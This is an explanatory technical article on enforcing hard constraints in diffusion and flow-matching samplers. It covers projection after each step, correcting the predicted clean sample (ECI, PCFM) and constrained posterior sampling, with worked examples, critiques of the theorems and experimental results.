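# Enforcing hard constraints on generative models by projecting each sampling step onto a valid set

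## How generative samplers work and what a hard constraint demands

Constrained sampling makes a generative model return only outputs that obey a stated rule. A generative model is a neural network, together with a procedure for running it, that learns from examples to produce new ones like them, such as images, proteins, weather maps or text. This training does not ensure that a new output obeys the rules the examples obey. A simulated fluid can look right in every frame and still gain mass between frames, and a generated data file can read naturally but lack its closing bracket. Most current models build an output in many small steps, so a rule can be enforced along the way. Some methods move the partial output, after each step, to a nearby point that obeys the rule. Others rule out any step that would break it.

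### Samplers that work in steps

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Its designers first fix a forward process, which takes a real example x and degrades it gradually, shrinking it slightly and adding a little Gaussian noise each time until only noise remains. Gaussian noises add up to Gaussian noise, so a single formula gives the state after any number of steps t:

xₜ = aₜ·x + bₜ·ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, aₜ falls from 1 towards 0 and bₜ rises from 0 towards 1. During training the network receives xₜ and t and estimates the clean x, and the training procedure reduces the squared error of that estimate. A network with this job is a denoiser. (Many implementations estimate ε instead. Given xₜ, either quantity determines the other.)

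The sampler starts from pure noise and takes a series of reverse steps. At each step, the denoiser estimates the finished output (the predicted clean sample), and the sampler moves part of the way towards that estimate, then adds back a smaller amount of fresh noise. The original method typically needs 1,000 steps, according to the monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025). Even the best possible denoiser returns only the average of all the clean examples that could have produced the current noisy sample xₜ. Early in sampling, this average is blurry. It can also break a rule that every example obeys. For instance, the midpoint of two points on a circle lies inside the circle, not on it.

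The same network supplies the score, the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, which points from any location towards places where noisy data are denser. If the forward process only adds noise, with standard deviation σ, the score at xₜ equals the predicted clean sample minus xₜ, divided by σ². Langevin dynamics uses the score directly, by repeating the update

x ← x + η·score(x) + √(2η)·ε

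with a small step size η. The score pulls the sample towards likely regions, and the noise keeps all samples from sliding to the same peak.

Flow matching can generate samples without adding fresh noise at each step. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version, which draws a straight line from a noise point ε to a data point x, so that xₜ = (1 − t)·ε + t·x, and trains a network to predict the velocity along that line, x − ε. Many such lines pass near any given location, and the network learns their average velocity there. Sampling starts at one noise point and follows the learned velocity field v from t = 0 to t = 1 in small increments, x ← x + Δt·v(x, t), which amounts to solving a differential equation numerically. The starting point therefore determines the output. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali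 and Marinescu, 2026) explains that, under mild conditions, every diffusion has a deterministic flow with the same distribution at each moment, so a correction designed for one kind of sampler often carries over to the other.

Graphs and text need a different kind of noise because their values are discrete. An edge, for example, is either present or absent, so it can't be changed by a small amount. A graph with N nodes can be stored as an N × N table, the adjacency matrix, whose entries record which nodes are connected. *From topology learning to graph generation* (Dong, Wai and colleagues, 2026) uses this representation throughout its review of the field. Discrete diffusion corrupts the table by changing entries at random, or corrupts a sentence by masking or swapping words, and the network learns the probabilities of the original values. The reverse process then jumps from one discrete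 state to another.

Most language models instead write from left to right. They rest on the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole sequence into a product:

p(x₁, …, x_D) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

At each step the network outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, and the sampler draws one token and appends it. In the basic scheme no later step revises that choice, so a single bad token can make the whole output invalid.

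### The valid set and projection onto it

The valid set C is the set of all outputs that satisfy the rule. *HardFlow* (2025), a method for flow-matching models, defines hard constraints as conditions that a sample must meet to be valid, whereas a soft constraint only makes some outputs preferable to others. An inequality such as ‖x‖ ≤ 1 gives a solid ball. An equality such as x₁ + x₂ = 1, which could require two shares to add up to a fixed total, gives a line. A combinatorial rule such as "this directed graph contains no cycle" gives a set of separate graphs with no continuous path between them.

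When an equality restricts valid points to a line, a sampler will almost never land exactly on it, because a line has no area and computer arithmetic rounds. Researchers therefore write the rule as a function c(x) that is zero on the valid set and positive elsewhere, and accept any x for which c(x) is small enough. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe, 2026) accepts values up to 4 × 10⁻⁴ in one test and 4 × 10⁻⁶ in another, so a claim of "100% valid" means little without the tolerance.

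Projection replaces a point by the nearest point of the valid set:

P_C(x) = the y in C that minimises ‖y − x‖²

The point (0.9, 0.5) is off the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 because its coordinates sum to 1.4, which is 0.4 too much. The shortest path to the line is perpendicular to it, along the direction (1, 1), so both coordinates decrease by the same amount, 0.2, and the projection is (0.7, 0.3). This moves the point by √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28. Subtracting the full 0.4 from the first coordinate would also reach the line, at (0.5, 0.5), but would move the point by 0.4.

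Other sets have equally simple projection formulas. A point x outside the unit ball projects to x/‖x‖, and clipping pixel values to the range 0 to 255 is a projection onto a box. If a set is closed and convex (it contains the straight segment between any two of its points), the nearest point always exists and is unique. If the set is not convex, the nearest point may not be unique. For example, every point on a circle is equally far from its centre. For graphs, distance usually means the number of edges changed, and no known algorithm for finding the fewest deletions that remove every directed cycle is fast on all inputs.

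Rules also differ in how much information they give a sampler. *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (Huan, Lu and Aeron, 2026) covers the case with the least information, where a program reports only whether x is valid. Gradient guidance needs a measure of how far x is from being valid, and that measure must change smoothly with x. Projection needs a way to find the nearest valid point.

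### Why valid training data and soft pressure are not enough

Training only on valid examples does not guarantee valid samples. Huan and colleagues trained a plain flow-matching model on points inside a unit ball, and 97.6% of its samples fell inside the ball in 8 dimensions and 90.9% in 20. They also trained on patches from a numerical solver for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaotic behaviour in space and time. Only 14.19% of the generated patches followed the equation within the set tolerance.

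Generative models break hard constraints partly because valid examples don't directly show where invalidity begins. Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Integration Matters*, where a plain diffusion model trained on simulated balls that bounce in a box and never overlap had an overlap violation rate of 39.82%. Graph models also break rules that every graph in their training data obeys. For flows there is also a mathematical reason. An exact flow maps the whole space one-to-one onto itself, and the Gaussian noise it starts from reaches every region, so its outputs do too. Any invalid region of positive volume therefore receives some probability, however little.

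Penalties add a term to the training loss that grows with the violation. How much this helps depends heavily on which states the penalty is applied to. Liang and colleagues compared the states used in training, which are real examples with noise added, with the states that arise during generation. At low noise the training states are nearly valid already, so the penalty is close to zero and has little effect, while the sampler's own states still carry violations from earlier steps. In the bouncing-ball test, an existing penalty method left overlap rates of 40.91% when the model was trained from scratch and 29.15% when it was fine-tuned from the plain model.

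Better-targeted training does much better. Liang and colleagues run the entire sampler during training, penalise the finished output, and keep a learned correction term at generation time, which reduced overlaps to 0.01%. Huan and colleagues raise the weight of the constraint term whenever the share of valid samples falls below a target. With a target of 98% on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky task, they reached 97.74%, compared with 43.17% for an earlier method with a hand-set weight. These large improvements may be enough for many uses, but they don't ensure that any given sample is valid. The theorem behind the second method guarantees only the target rate minus an error term that depends on how well the network has learned.

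Conditioning and guidance act on the sampler's direction. In conditioning, the network receives the desired property as an extra input. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024) report in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* that a model of physical motion conditioned on the required positions still failed to meet them. Guidance subtracts the gradient of the violation, multiplied by a strength γ, from the score, which pushes every step towards validity. Violations remain if γ is too small, but too large a γ pushes the sample into regions where the denoiser has had no training and its estimates are unreliable. Liang and colleagues found that one guidance method removed every overlap between balls but made their motion jittery: the largest jump between frames nearly tripled and the largest error in kinetic energy rose about seventyfold. On predicted road traffic, the same method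 only reduced the off-road rate from 9.03% to 3.78%.

Enforcing a constraint during sampling guarantees valid output, whatever the network has learned, if the last operation on every output is an exact projection or if the sampler rejects every invalid move. In the ball experiments of Huan and colleagues, the projected sampler of Christopher and colleagues returned 100% valid points in both 8 and 20 dimensions. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the projector, the algorithm that carries out the projection. PCFM, another method that corrects samples during generation, also returned 100% valid points on the balls, but on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky patches only 6.03% of its samples were valid, fewer than from the model without any correction.

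### The right distribution, and what it costs

Validity alone is easy to obtain. A program that returns the same valid graph every time has a perfect feasibility rate, the share of returned samples that satisfy the rule, and is useless. What a user normally wants is the model's own distribution with the invalid outputs removed. Write p(x) for the model's distribution and P(valid) for the total probability it gives to the valid set. The constrained distribution is

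p_C(x) = p(x) / P(valid) if x is valid, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model produces outputs A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only A and C are valid. Then P(valid) is 0.6, and the constrained distribution gives A two thirds and C one third. A remains twice as likely as C.

Rejection sampling draws from this distribution exactly. It runs the unconstrained model repeatedly until an output is valid. If q = 1 − P(valid) is the chance that a draw fails, the probability that the first accepted output is a particular valid x is p(x)(1 + q + q² + …) = p(x)/P(valid). The average number of draws per sample is 1/P(valid). For the 20-dimensional ball that is 1.1, so there is little reason to use a more complex method. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky model it is about 7, which is tolerable.

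The number of draws rejection sampling needs grows quickly with the number of rules an output must satisfy. If the rules are independent and each holds with probability 0.99, it needs fewer than three draws on average for 100 rules and about 23,000 for 1,000 rules. For an exact equality, P(valid) is usually zero and the loop never ends, so rejection sampling also needs a tolerance. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe use it as their reference on two-dimensional problems. They accept points within a small tolerance of the valid curve and then move them closer with a few gradient steps, so the reference is slightly approximate. Rejection sampling is also exact only relative to the model, so if p gives too much weight to one kind of valid output, p_C does too.

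The likelihood of an output is the probability, or for continuous data the density, that the model assigns to it. Token-by-token models compute it exactly as the product of the step probabilities, and flows allow an unbiased estimate. For a diffusion model, computing the likelihood would require a sum over every noisy path that could have led to the output, so practitioners compute the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the log-likelihood and also underlies the training loss.

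A constrained sampler should return only valid outputs, draw them from the constrained distribution, and have a computable likelihood, for instance so that two models can be compared on the same data. Rejection sampling nearly meets all three requirements when the underlying model has a computable likelihood, because the share of accepted draws estimates P(valid), the only other quantity needed to compute p_C. Its weakness is running time, and faster methods generally sacrifice the correct distribution, the computable likelihood, or both.

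## Projecting the noisy sample after every step

Projected Diffusion Models (PDM), a sampler that Christopher and colleagues proposed in 2024, projects the noisy sample onto the valid set after every update. A single run therefore returns a valid sample, without the repeated draws of rejection sampling. Because only the sampling procedure changes, a user can impose a new rule on an existing network, even a rule that none of its training examples obeys.

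### The algorithm

PDM uses a score-based model, a kind of diffusion model that samples by Langevin dynamics at a series of falling noise levels σ_T, …, σ₁. At each level the network supplies the score of data with that much noise added. An unconstrained sampler makes M Langevin updates at one level, then uses the result as its starting point at the next lower level. PDM adds a projection to each update:

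1. Draw x from Gaussian noise at the highest level, σ_T.
2. At level σₜ, set the step size γₜ = σₜ² / (2σ_T²).
3. Compute the score at x, draw fresh noise ε, and replace x by P_C(x + γₜ·score(x) + √(2γₜ)·ε).
4. Repeat step 3 until it has run M times, then go to the next lower level and return to step 2.
5. After the lowest level, return x.

Christopher and colleagues used 10 noise levels and 100 updates at each, so one sample takes 1,000 network evaluations and up to 1,000 projections.

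Suppose the rule is again x₁ + x₂ = 1, the current point is (0.7, 0.3), and the score and the noise together move it by (0.10, 0.06), to (0.80, 0.36). The coordinates now sum to 1.16, so the projection subtracts 0.08 from each and returns (0.72, 0.28). This removes the part of the move perpendicular to the line, (0.08, 0.08), and keeps the part along it, (0.02, −0.02). For a rule of this kind, PDM amounts to ordinary Langevin dynamics confined to the line.

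The step size shrinks with the square of the noise level. The random part of an update has standard deviation √(2γₜ) = σₜ/σ_T in each coordinate, which falls from 1 at the highest noise level to 0.01 when the noise level is a hundredth of its initial value. The projections shrink too, because after the first one every update starts from a valid point and can't end farther from the valid set than the length of the update, whatever the set's shape.

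Computing the projections can take much longer than running the network, and Christopher and colleagues suggest several ways to save time. Consecutive projections solve nearly the same problem, so an iterative solver can start from its previous solution. They found that this warm-starting cut the overhead substantially. The sampler can also make fewer updates per noise level, project after only some updates, or skip projections at high noise and begin them at a chosen later level. With any of these changes, the final sample is still valid as long as the last update ends in a projection, but Christopher and colleagues describe a late start as a trade-off between computing time and sample quality.

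### What the theorems establish

PDM ends with a projection, so if the projector is exact, its samples are valid whatever the network has learned. If the valid set is convex, any valid point that is closer to x than its valid neighbours is also the closest valid point overall, so a standard solver can approximate the projection to any desired accuracy. Christopher and colleagues therefore state their feasibility guarantee for convex sets and any learned density.

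Their main theorem, Theorem 5.2, compares two ways of making the next update. Write U(x) for the result of one Langevin update from x, before any projection, and Error(y) for the squared distance from y to the valid set. The theorem states that, once the chain has run long enough at a given noise level,

E[Error(U(x))] ≥ E[Error(U(P_C(x)))]

where E is the average over the random noise. An update that starts from the projected point therefore lands, on average, at least as close to the valid set as an update that starts from x itself. The interesting case is a model whose most likely outputs are invalid. An unprojected chain drifts towards them and stays there, while a projected chain returns to the valid set each time and can only leave it by one step. A corollary adds that the cost of the projection falls towards zero as the step size shrinks, which also follows from the bound on the length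 of an update.

Christopher and colleagues' theorem assumes that the score is convex, which is hard to interpret because convexity is a property of functions that return a single number, and the score is a vector. An earlier version of the paper, *Projected Generative Diffusion Models for Constraint Satisfaction* (2024), makes a clearer assumption, that the negative log of the density is convex. Such a density is called log-concave and has no separate peaks. A single Gaussian is log-concave, but a mixture of two well-separated Gaussians is not, and neither would a realistic distribution of images or robot paths be.

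The proof also has a weak step. It establishes the inequality without noise, then adds the noise back on the grounds that it averages to zero. But the expected distance to a set depends on the set's shape as well as the starting point. For example, noise added at the corner of a square moves a point farther outside, on average, than the same noise added at the middle of an edge.

A later paper from this line of work, *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025), replaces convexity with a weaker condition, prox-regularity, under which every point close enough to the set still has a unique nearest point in it. It bounds the distance to the valid set after each step by a fraction of the previous distance plus an error term. Like Theorem 5.2, this bound doesn't describe how the samples spread out inside the valid set, so a sampler that always returned the same valid point would satisfy both results.

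### Likelihood maximisation and sampling

Christopher and colleagues justify the projections by treating sampling as optimisation. A Langevin update is a step of gradient ascent on the log density plus random noise. They argue that the random noise becomes negligible as the noise level falls, so sampling is in effect a search for the most likely output. Requiring every intermediate x to lie in C makes this a constrained optimisation problem, for which the standard method is to project after each gradient step. They conclude that PDM samples converge to the most likely valid point.

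If this were literally true, PDM would be a poor generative model. A log-concave density on a convex set usually has one most likely point, so every run would return that point. For a one-dimensional standard Gaussian restricted to x ≥ 1, the most likely value is exactly 1, but the average is about 1.53 and about one draw in seven exceeds 2.

*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes a search for the images a diffusion model rates as very likely, which found blurry pictures and unnatural cartoons with higher likelihood than the model's ordinary samples. Maximising the likelihood more successfully would therefore make the output less realistic.

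In PDM, the noise added in each update is about 2σ_T times as large as the pull of the score at every noise level. At noise level σₜ the score has a typical size of 1/σₜ per coordinate, so the pull in one update is about γₜ/σₜ = σₜ/(2σ_T²), while the noise is σₜ/σ_T. Both shrink during sampling, but the noise never becomes negligible compared with the pull, so different runs can still end at different points.

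*Sampling from a log-concave distribution with Projected Langevin Monte Carlo* (Bubeck, Eldan and Lehec, 2015) proved that projected Langevin dynamics can approximately sample a smooth log-concave density on a bounded convex set in a number of steps polynomial in the dimension. For the uniform distribution, the bound grows roughly as n⁷, where n is the dimension, which is ten million for n = 10 before constants and logarithmic factors. This upper bound may be very pessimistic, but the result does not guarantee that PDM samples the constrained distribution, because PDM makes 100 updates per noise level on images with tens of thousands of pixels and uses a learned score for a density with many peaks.

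Projection can distort the distribution when the steps are not small. Every update that overshoots the boundary of the valid set ends exactly on it, so too many samples collect there. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, reports this in a two-dimensional test, where the projected samples mostly gathered at the boundary. *Learning Flow Distributions via Projection-Constrained Diffusion on Manifolds* (2026), which applies the same scheme to incompressible fluids, warns that projection alone can also distort the statistics under linear equality constraints, even though their valid sets have no such boundary.

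The rule describes clean outputs, but PDM imposes it on noisy samples. Christopher and colleagues acknowledge that projecting these samples moves them away from the distribution the network has learned. They accept this drawback, and conjecture that building the constraint into the forward process as well would make training require more computation and the samples worse.

### Four experiments

Christopher and colleagues tested PDM on four tasks, mainly against three alternatives: a conditional model, the same model with one projection at the end, and PDM's own score model with one projection at the end. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a pretrained network's representations of generated and real examples, with lower values being better.

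The porosity task was to generate microscope images of a material with a prescribed porosity, the share of its area that is damaged. The training images were 64 × 64 patches from a single 3,000 × 3,000 micrograph, enlarged to 256 × 256, and the prescribed porosities were far from those in the data. A pixel counts as damaged if its value, on a scale from −1 to 1, is below zero. The projector sorts the pixels by value. If the target is 20,000 damaged pixels and the image has 19,500, it moves the 500 undamaged pixels closest to zero just below it and leaves the rest unchanged.

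Every PDM image had exactly the prescribed porosity, while the conditional model often missed it. PDM's FID was 30.7 and the conditional model's was 31.7, but the scores varied too much (±6.8 and ±15.6) to show a difference in quality. Christopher and colleagues list this task among those where their guarantee for convex sets matters, but its valid set is not convex. For example, if a two-pixel image must have exactly one damaged pixel, (−1, 1) and (1, −1) are valid, but their midpoint (0, 0) has no damaged pixel. The guarantee still holds because sorting solves this non-convex projection problem.

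In the falling-object task, models generate short videos that obey the law of gravity. The data were 1,000 six-frame clips of an object falling from rest under Earth's gravity, with a tenth held out for testing. The constraint fixes the object's position in every frame. To enforce it, the projector identifies the object's pixels, paints over them in white, and redraws the object at the correct position. Like a projection, this leaves valid frames unchanged, but Christopher and colleagues don't show that it finds the nearest valid frame, so it is closer to a repair applied at every step. PDM placed every object exactly, including under the Moon's gravity, which no training clip followed. The conditional model produced no exactly correct video in 100 runs, even though it received two true frames as input. Its FID was better, at 22.5 against PDM's 26.5.

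The human motion experiment used HumanML3D, a collection of recorded movements with text captions. The projector sets the lowest point of the figure to floor height and keeps the torso and limbs at fixed lengths. PDM had no violations of the floor rule and an FID of 0.71, against 0.63 for the conditional model. PhysDiff, an earlier method that passes the motion through a physics simulator during sampling, reached an FID of 0.43 in its best configuration but left some figures floating above the floor or sinking into it. The floor rule is also cruder than real physics, since it would prevent a person from ever jumping if the projector applied it to every frame.

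Path planning was the hardest of the tasks. The model generates a path as a series of points between given start and end positions. Christopher and colleagues added obstacles that were absent during training, so some of the training paths now ran into them. They projected using an interior-point method, a general-purpose solver for constrained optimisation. The constraints require every segment of the path to stay at least one radius away from the centre of each circular obstacle, and other shapes are represented as groups of circles. On two maps, 100% of single PDM paths avoided all obstacles, compared with 77.1% and 53.3% for the conditional model. Path lengths were similar.

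The table shows FID and the average running time per sample.

| | PDM | Score model, one final projection | Conditional model | Conditional model, one final projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porosity, FID | 30.7 | 41.7 | 31.7 | 46.4 |
| Falling object, FID | 26.5 | 52.5 | 22.5 | 53.0 |
| Porosity, seconds | 26.89 | 26.01 | 18.51 | 18.54 |
| Falling object, seconds | 48.85 | 27.58 | 35.30 | 36.63 |
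| Human motion, seconds | 682.40 | – | 13.79 | – |
| Path planning, seconds | 383.40 | – | 0.56 | 106.41 |

A single projection at the end gives the same guarantee as PDM when the projector is exact, but it roughly doubled the FID on falling objects. The sampler has no steps left to adapt the rest of the image to the change, so any trace of the edit remains. When PDM moves the object early, hundreds of later updates can blend it into its surroundings. The distribution suffers a similar effect in the Gaussian example with x ≥ 1, where one projection at the end would put 84% of all samples exactly at 1. *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2025) tested a method that samples valid values exactly instead of projecting. Using it only in the last diffusion step ensured validity but did not improve the samples, while a version that also acted at intermediate steps produced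 better images than the unconstrained model.

On path planning, the final projection didn't ensure valid paths. The conditional model had the same success rates with a final projection as without one (77.1% and 53.3%), and Christopher and colleagues report that projecting the score model's paths once was no better.

The running times weaken the case for PDM on this task, though. In the time PDM needs for one path, the conditional model can generate about 680. Drawing paths until one is clear of obstacles would therefore be much faster, unless the conditional model almost never succeeds on that problem. Its success rates varied widely (±29.2 and ±35.7 percentage points), so there may be such problems. The comparison also disadvantages PDM, because its solver ran on two CPU cores while the networks ran on two GPUs, and Christopher and colleagues had not optimised the code. Zhang and colleagues,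 on their own maze tasks, measured a much smaller overhead of roughly four to seven times per step. For porosity, where the projection is a sort, projecting after every step took only 3% longer than projecting once at the end.

How well PDM works also depends on the type of diffusion model. When Christopher and colleagues applied repeated projections to models trained with the ELBO instead of the score-matching objective, the FID rose to 113.8 on falling objects and 388.2 on porosity, and the porosity images were unusable. With another score-based sampler, which sets the step size from the relative lengths of the score and the noise, PDM did slightly better on falling objects but was less stable on other tasks. That sampler's step size doesn't always decrease, so the corollary about shrinking projections doesn't apply.

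### When the valid set is not convex

In path planning, the valid set is the space outside the obstacles, and a point can have more than one nearest valid point. If an obstacle is a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0), the points (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) are 0.02 apart, but they project to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are 2 apart. A tiny difference in the noise can therefore change which side of the obstacle a path goes around. Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points.

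A general-purpose solver may also fail to find the nearest point. It improves an initial guess by small changes, so it can stop at a valid path that is much farther away than necessary. This only distorts the distribution of samples. The solver can also get stuck at an invalid path, for instance one between two obstacles that can't move away from one without hitting the other. In that case, the result is no longer guaranteed to satisfy the constraints.

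Projecting at every step makes these failures less likely, because each projection after the first starts one short update away from a valid point. This plausibly explains why PDM succeeded on every path while single projections did not. Projecting at every step can still fail under harder constraints. In *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints* (2025), the projector did not converge for any sample at any time step once it had to enforce the protein's detailed local geometry. For groups of robots that must avoid one another, *Simultaneous Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Projected Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces the non-convex projection with a convex approximation and solves it with an augmented Lagrangian method. This method assigns a weight to each violation, raises the weight while the violation persists, and adds a further penalty to keep the process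 stable.

A user can still protect against an unreliable projector by checking each finished sample and discarding those that fail. The sampler then returns only valid outputs, but like rejection sampling it may need many runs, and on the protein task it would never have returned anything.

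## Correcting the predicted final sample instead of the noisy one

PDM applies a rule about finished outputs to noisy states, where the rule may make no sense. Suppose a flow-matching model generates the density of a fluid in four grid cells, and the finished values must add up to 10. At t = 0.5, the state is an equal mix of noise and data. The sum of four standard Gaussian noise values has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so the state's total is typically about 5, give or take 1. Forcing the total to 10 moves the state five standard deviations away, into a region where the network has had almost no training. Likewise, a boundary cell that must end at 3 should be near 1.5 at this point. Liang (2025), in *Chance-constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-aware Generation*, says this mismatch is why repeated projection disturbs sampling.

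For a linear rule, such as a fixed total, a user could work out the right total for each noise level. A nonlinear equation that links neighbouring cells has no such simple counterpart, because the noise in each cell hides the relation between them. But the network also predicts a clean sample at every step, and a rule about finished outputs applies directly to this prediction. The sampler can correct the prediction and then mix noise back in to reach the next noise level. The network then receives a state with the usual amount of noise, and the remaining steps can adapt the rest of the output to the correction.

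Because the prediction is an average, correcting it can still send sampling in the wrong direction when the valid set is curved. Suppose the squares of two cells must add up to 25, and the fields (5, 0) and (0, 5) are equally likely. Early in sampling, a perfect denoiser predicts (2.5, 2.5), and projection moves this to (3.54, 3.54), which resembles neither field. Linear equalities don't have this problem, since the average of several fields that each total 10 also totals 10.

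### A conservation law in numbers

Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Free Generation for Hard-Constrained Systems*, proposed a sampler for flow-matching models that extrapolates, corrects and interpolates (ECI). To go from time t to a later time s, it does the following:

1. Follow the current velocity straight to the end: x̂ = xₜ + (1 − t)·v(xₜ, t).
2. Replace x̂ by a valid field y.
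3. Mix the noise ε from the start of the run back in: xₛ = (1 − s)·ε + s·y.

Take a step from t = 0.5 to s = 0.6, and suppose that the predicted field is (2.0, 3.0, 3.4, 2.0). Its total is 10.4, which is 0.4 too much. The projection spreads the excess evenly, subtracting 0.1 from each cell, and gives (1.9, 2.9, 3.3, 1.9). This moves the field by 0.2. Multiplying every cell by 10/10.4 would also restore the total but would move the field by 0.206. (Scaling does have one advantage: it can't turn a nearly empty cell negative, as an even shift can.)

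If the starting noise was (0.5, −1.0, 0.3, 1.0), the new state is 0.4 times this noise plus 0.6 times the corrected field, or (1.34, 1.34, 2.10, 1.54). Its total is 6.32, which is normal for a state that is still 40% noise. The next prediction may have a total of 10.1, and the sampler corrects it in the same way. In the last step s = 1, so the noise has weight zero and the sampler returns the corrected field y, whose total is 10 up to rounding error. This observation is the entire exactness proof of Cheng and colleagues, and it applies to any rule for which the correction is exact.

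ECI needs an explicit formula for the correction but no gradients. Cheng and colleagues give formulas for two kinds of rule. If a rule prescribes individual values, the sampler replaces the predicted values with them. If it prescribes a total over a region, the sampler shifts every value in the region by the same amount. The sampler can enforce several rules at once as long as their regions don't overlap, since otherwise enforcing one could break another.

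In the ECI tests, the model was trained on solutions of a differential equation with many different initial conditions, and the rule fixed one of them, which determines only 100 of the 10,000 values in a field. On the Stokes problem, in which an oscillating wall drags the fluid next to it, correcting only the finished field satisfied the rule exactly but left a sudden jump next to the corrected values. This method had a Fréchet Poseidon distance (a counterpart of FID based on a network pretrained on differential equations) of 13.08, compared with 13.34 for the uncorrected model and 0.076 for ECI. ECI took 0.065 seconds per sample. D-Flow, which optimises the starting noise by differentiating through the whole sampling run, took 28.8 seconds, and its samples still violated the rule.

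ECI was less accurate on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Its average field had a squared error of 7.96 × 10⁻², against 2.85 × 10⁻² for D-Flow and 0.85 × 10⁻² for a model trained with the initial condition as an input. Even this result took ten rounds of ECI at each time step, to spread information from the corrected cells to the others. More rounds don't always help, because they can erode what the network has learned about the equation. Cheng and colleagues offer only rules of thumb for choosing the number.

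ECI can also alter a sample that needs no correction. The plain sampler follows the current velocity v, and extending that direction backward in a straight line leads to the noise point xₜ − t·v. ECI uses the original noise ε instead. The two points are the same only if the path so far has been straight, and learned paths generally bend because the velocity at each location is an average over many training lines. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe's *Predict-Project-Renoise* replaces the original noise with new noise, and Cheng and colleagues offer this as an option that makes the samples less varied.

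### Nonlinear equations

For nonlinear rules there is usually no explicit projection formula. Utkarsh, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching* (PCFM), write the rules as h(x) = 0, where h returns m numbers, one for each equation. J is the m × n table of their derivatives with respect to the n values in the field. One Gauss–Newton correction is

x ← x − Jᵀ(J Jᵀ)⁻¹ h(x)

This is the smallest change that would remove the violation if h were linear. In the example with total 10.4, h(x) = 0.4, J = (1, 1, 1, 1) and J Jᵀ = 4, so the formula subtracts 0.1 from each cell, and one correction removes the violation exactly. A nonlinear constraint needs several corrections. If the squares of two cells must add up to 25 and the prediction is (3, 5), the sum of squares starts at 34, and successive corrections bring it to 25.6, 25.0035 and 25.0000001. Each violation is roughly proportional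 to the square of the one before it.

PCFM repeats four operations:

1. Run the flow from the current state to t = 1 with a cheap, coarse solver.
2. Apply one Gauss–Newton correction to the result.
3. Return to the next time along the straight line between the corrected field and the starting noise, as ECI does.
4. Adjust the noisy state slightly so that its own predicted endpoint comes closer to the valid set.

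After the last step, the method repeats the Gauss–Newton correction until the violation is below the tolerance. Utkarsh and colleagues prove that this final stage reaches machine precision if h is smooth, none of the equations is redundant, and the solver runs long enough. The proof also requires a good starting point, which they describe as a violation typically below 10⁻³. On a curved valid set, the corrections lead to a nearby valid field, but not always the nearest one.

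The table shows results from their tests on differential equations. The first three columns of numbers give the squared error of the average generated field, and the last two give the violation of the conservation law, all in units of 10⁻². PCFM's violation was zero to machine precision in every test.

| Equation and additional rule | PCFM, error | ECI, error | Uncorrected, error | ECI, violation | Uncorrected, violation |
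|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, initial state | 0.241 | 0.697 | 4.56 | 0 | 2.11 |
| Navier–Stokes, initial state | 4.59 | 5.23 | 16.5 | 0 | 18.6 |
| Reaction–diffusion, initial state | 0.026 | 0.324 | 2.92 | 6.00 | 3.87 |
| Burgers, boundary values | 0.335 | 0.359 | 4.86 | 15.7 | 6.91 |
| Burgers, initial state | 0.052 | 10.0 | 13.7 | 205 | 6.91 |

ECI did well on the heat and Navier–Stokes equations, whose conservation laws are linear. On the other three tests it violated conservation more than the uncorrected model did, because its formulas don't cover the nonlinear law. The uncorrected model's errors were large mostly because it received neither the initial state nor the boundary values. PCFM was not the best on every measure. D-Flow had a lower error (0.224) on the Burgers equation with prescribed boundary values, and ECI reproduced the spread of the true solutions better on that test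 and on reaction–diffusion.

Adding constraints can improve the samples. Solutions to the Burgers equation develop shocks, sudden jumps that the uncorrected model smears out. When Utkarsh and colleagues also imposed up to five local conservation steps near the start of the simulation, PCFM reproduced the jump more accurately and still satisfied the other constraints. They attribute this to the constraints complementing one another, and expect trade-offs when constraints conflict.

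PCFM handles only equations, not inequalities, and its accuracy depends on the solver. The condition on the starting point may explain its poor result on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation in the tests of Huan and colleagues. Kurtz and Davydov (2026), in *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows*, reimplemented PCFM for points that must lie on a circle. With one Gauss–Newton correction per step, the paths overshot and became very noisy, but repeating the correction eight times fixed this. *SNAP-FM* (2026) identifies these repeated nonlinear projections as the slowest part of PCFM and speeds them up with a sparse solver. The network also isn't trained on the states that follow a correction. Christopher, Warner and Fioretto (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching*, address this by including the projection in the training objective.

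### Many inequalities at once

Time series often have to obey many inequalities. For example, a stock's opening and closing prices must lie between its lowest and highest price on each day, and a user may also prescribe the average closing price. Narasimhan, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Posterior Sampling*, handle about 100 such rules with a general-purpose optimiser. At each step of a diffusion model with predicted clean sample x̂, they find the series z that minimises

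½·(‖z − x̂‖² + γₜ·V(z))

where V(z) is the sum of all violations. The weight γₜ grows from about 2.7 at the first step towards infinity at the last, so that the correction is weak while the predictions are still poor. The sampler then combines z with the network's current noise estimate to form the next state. Unlike ECI, it therefore behaves exactly like the ordinary sampler whenever the prediction is already valid.

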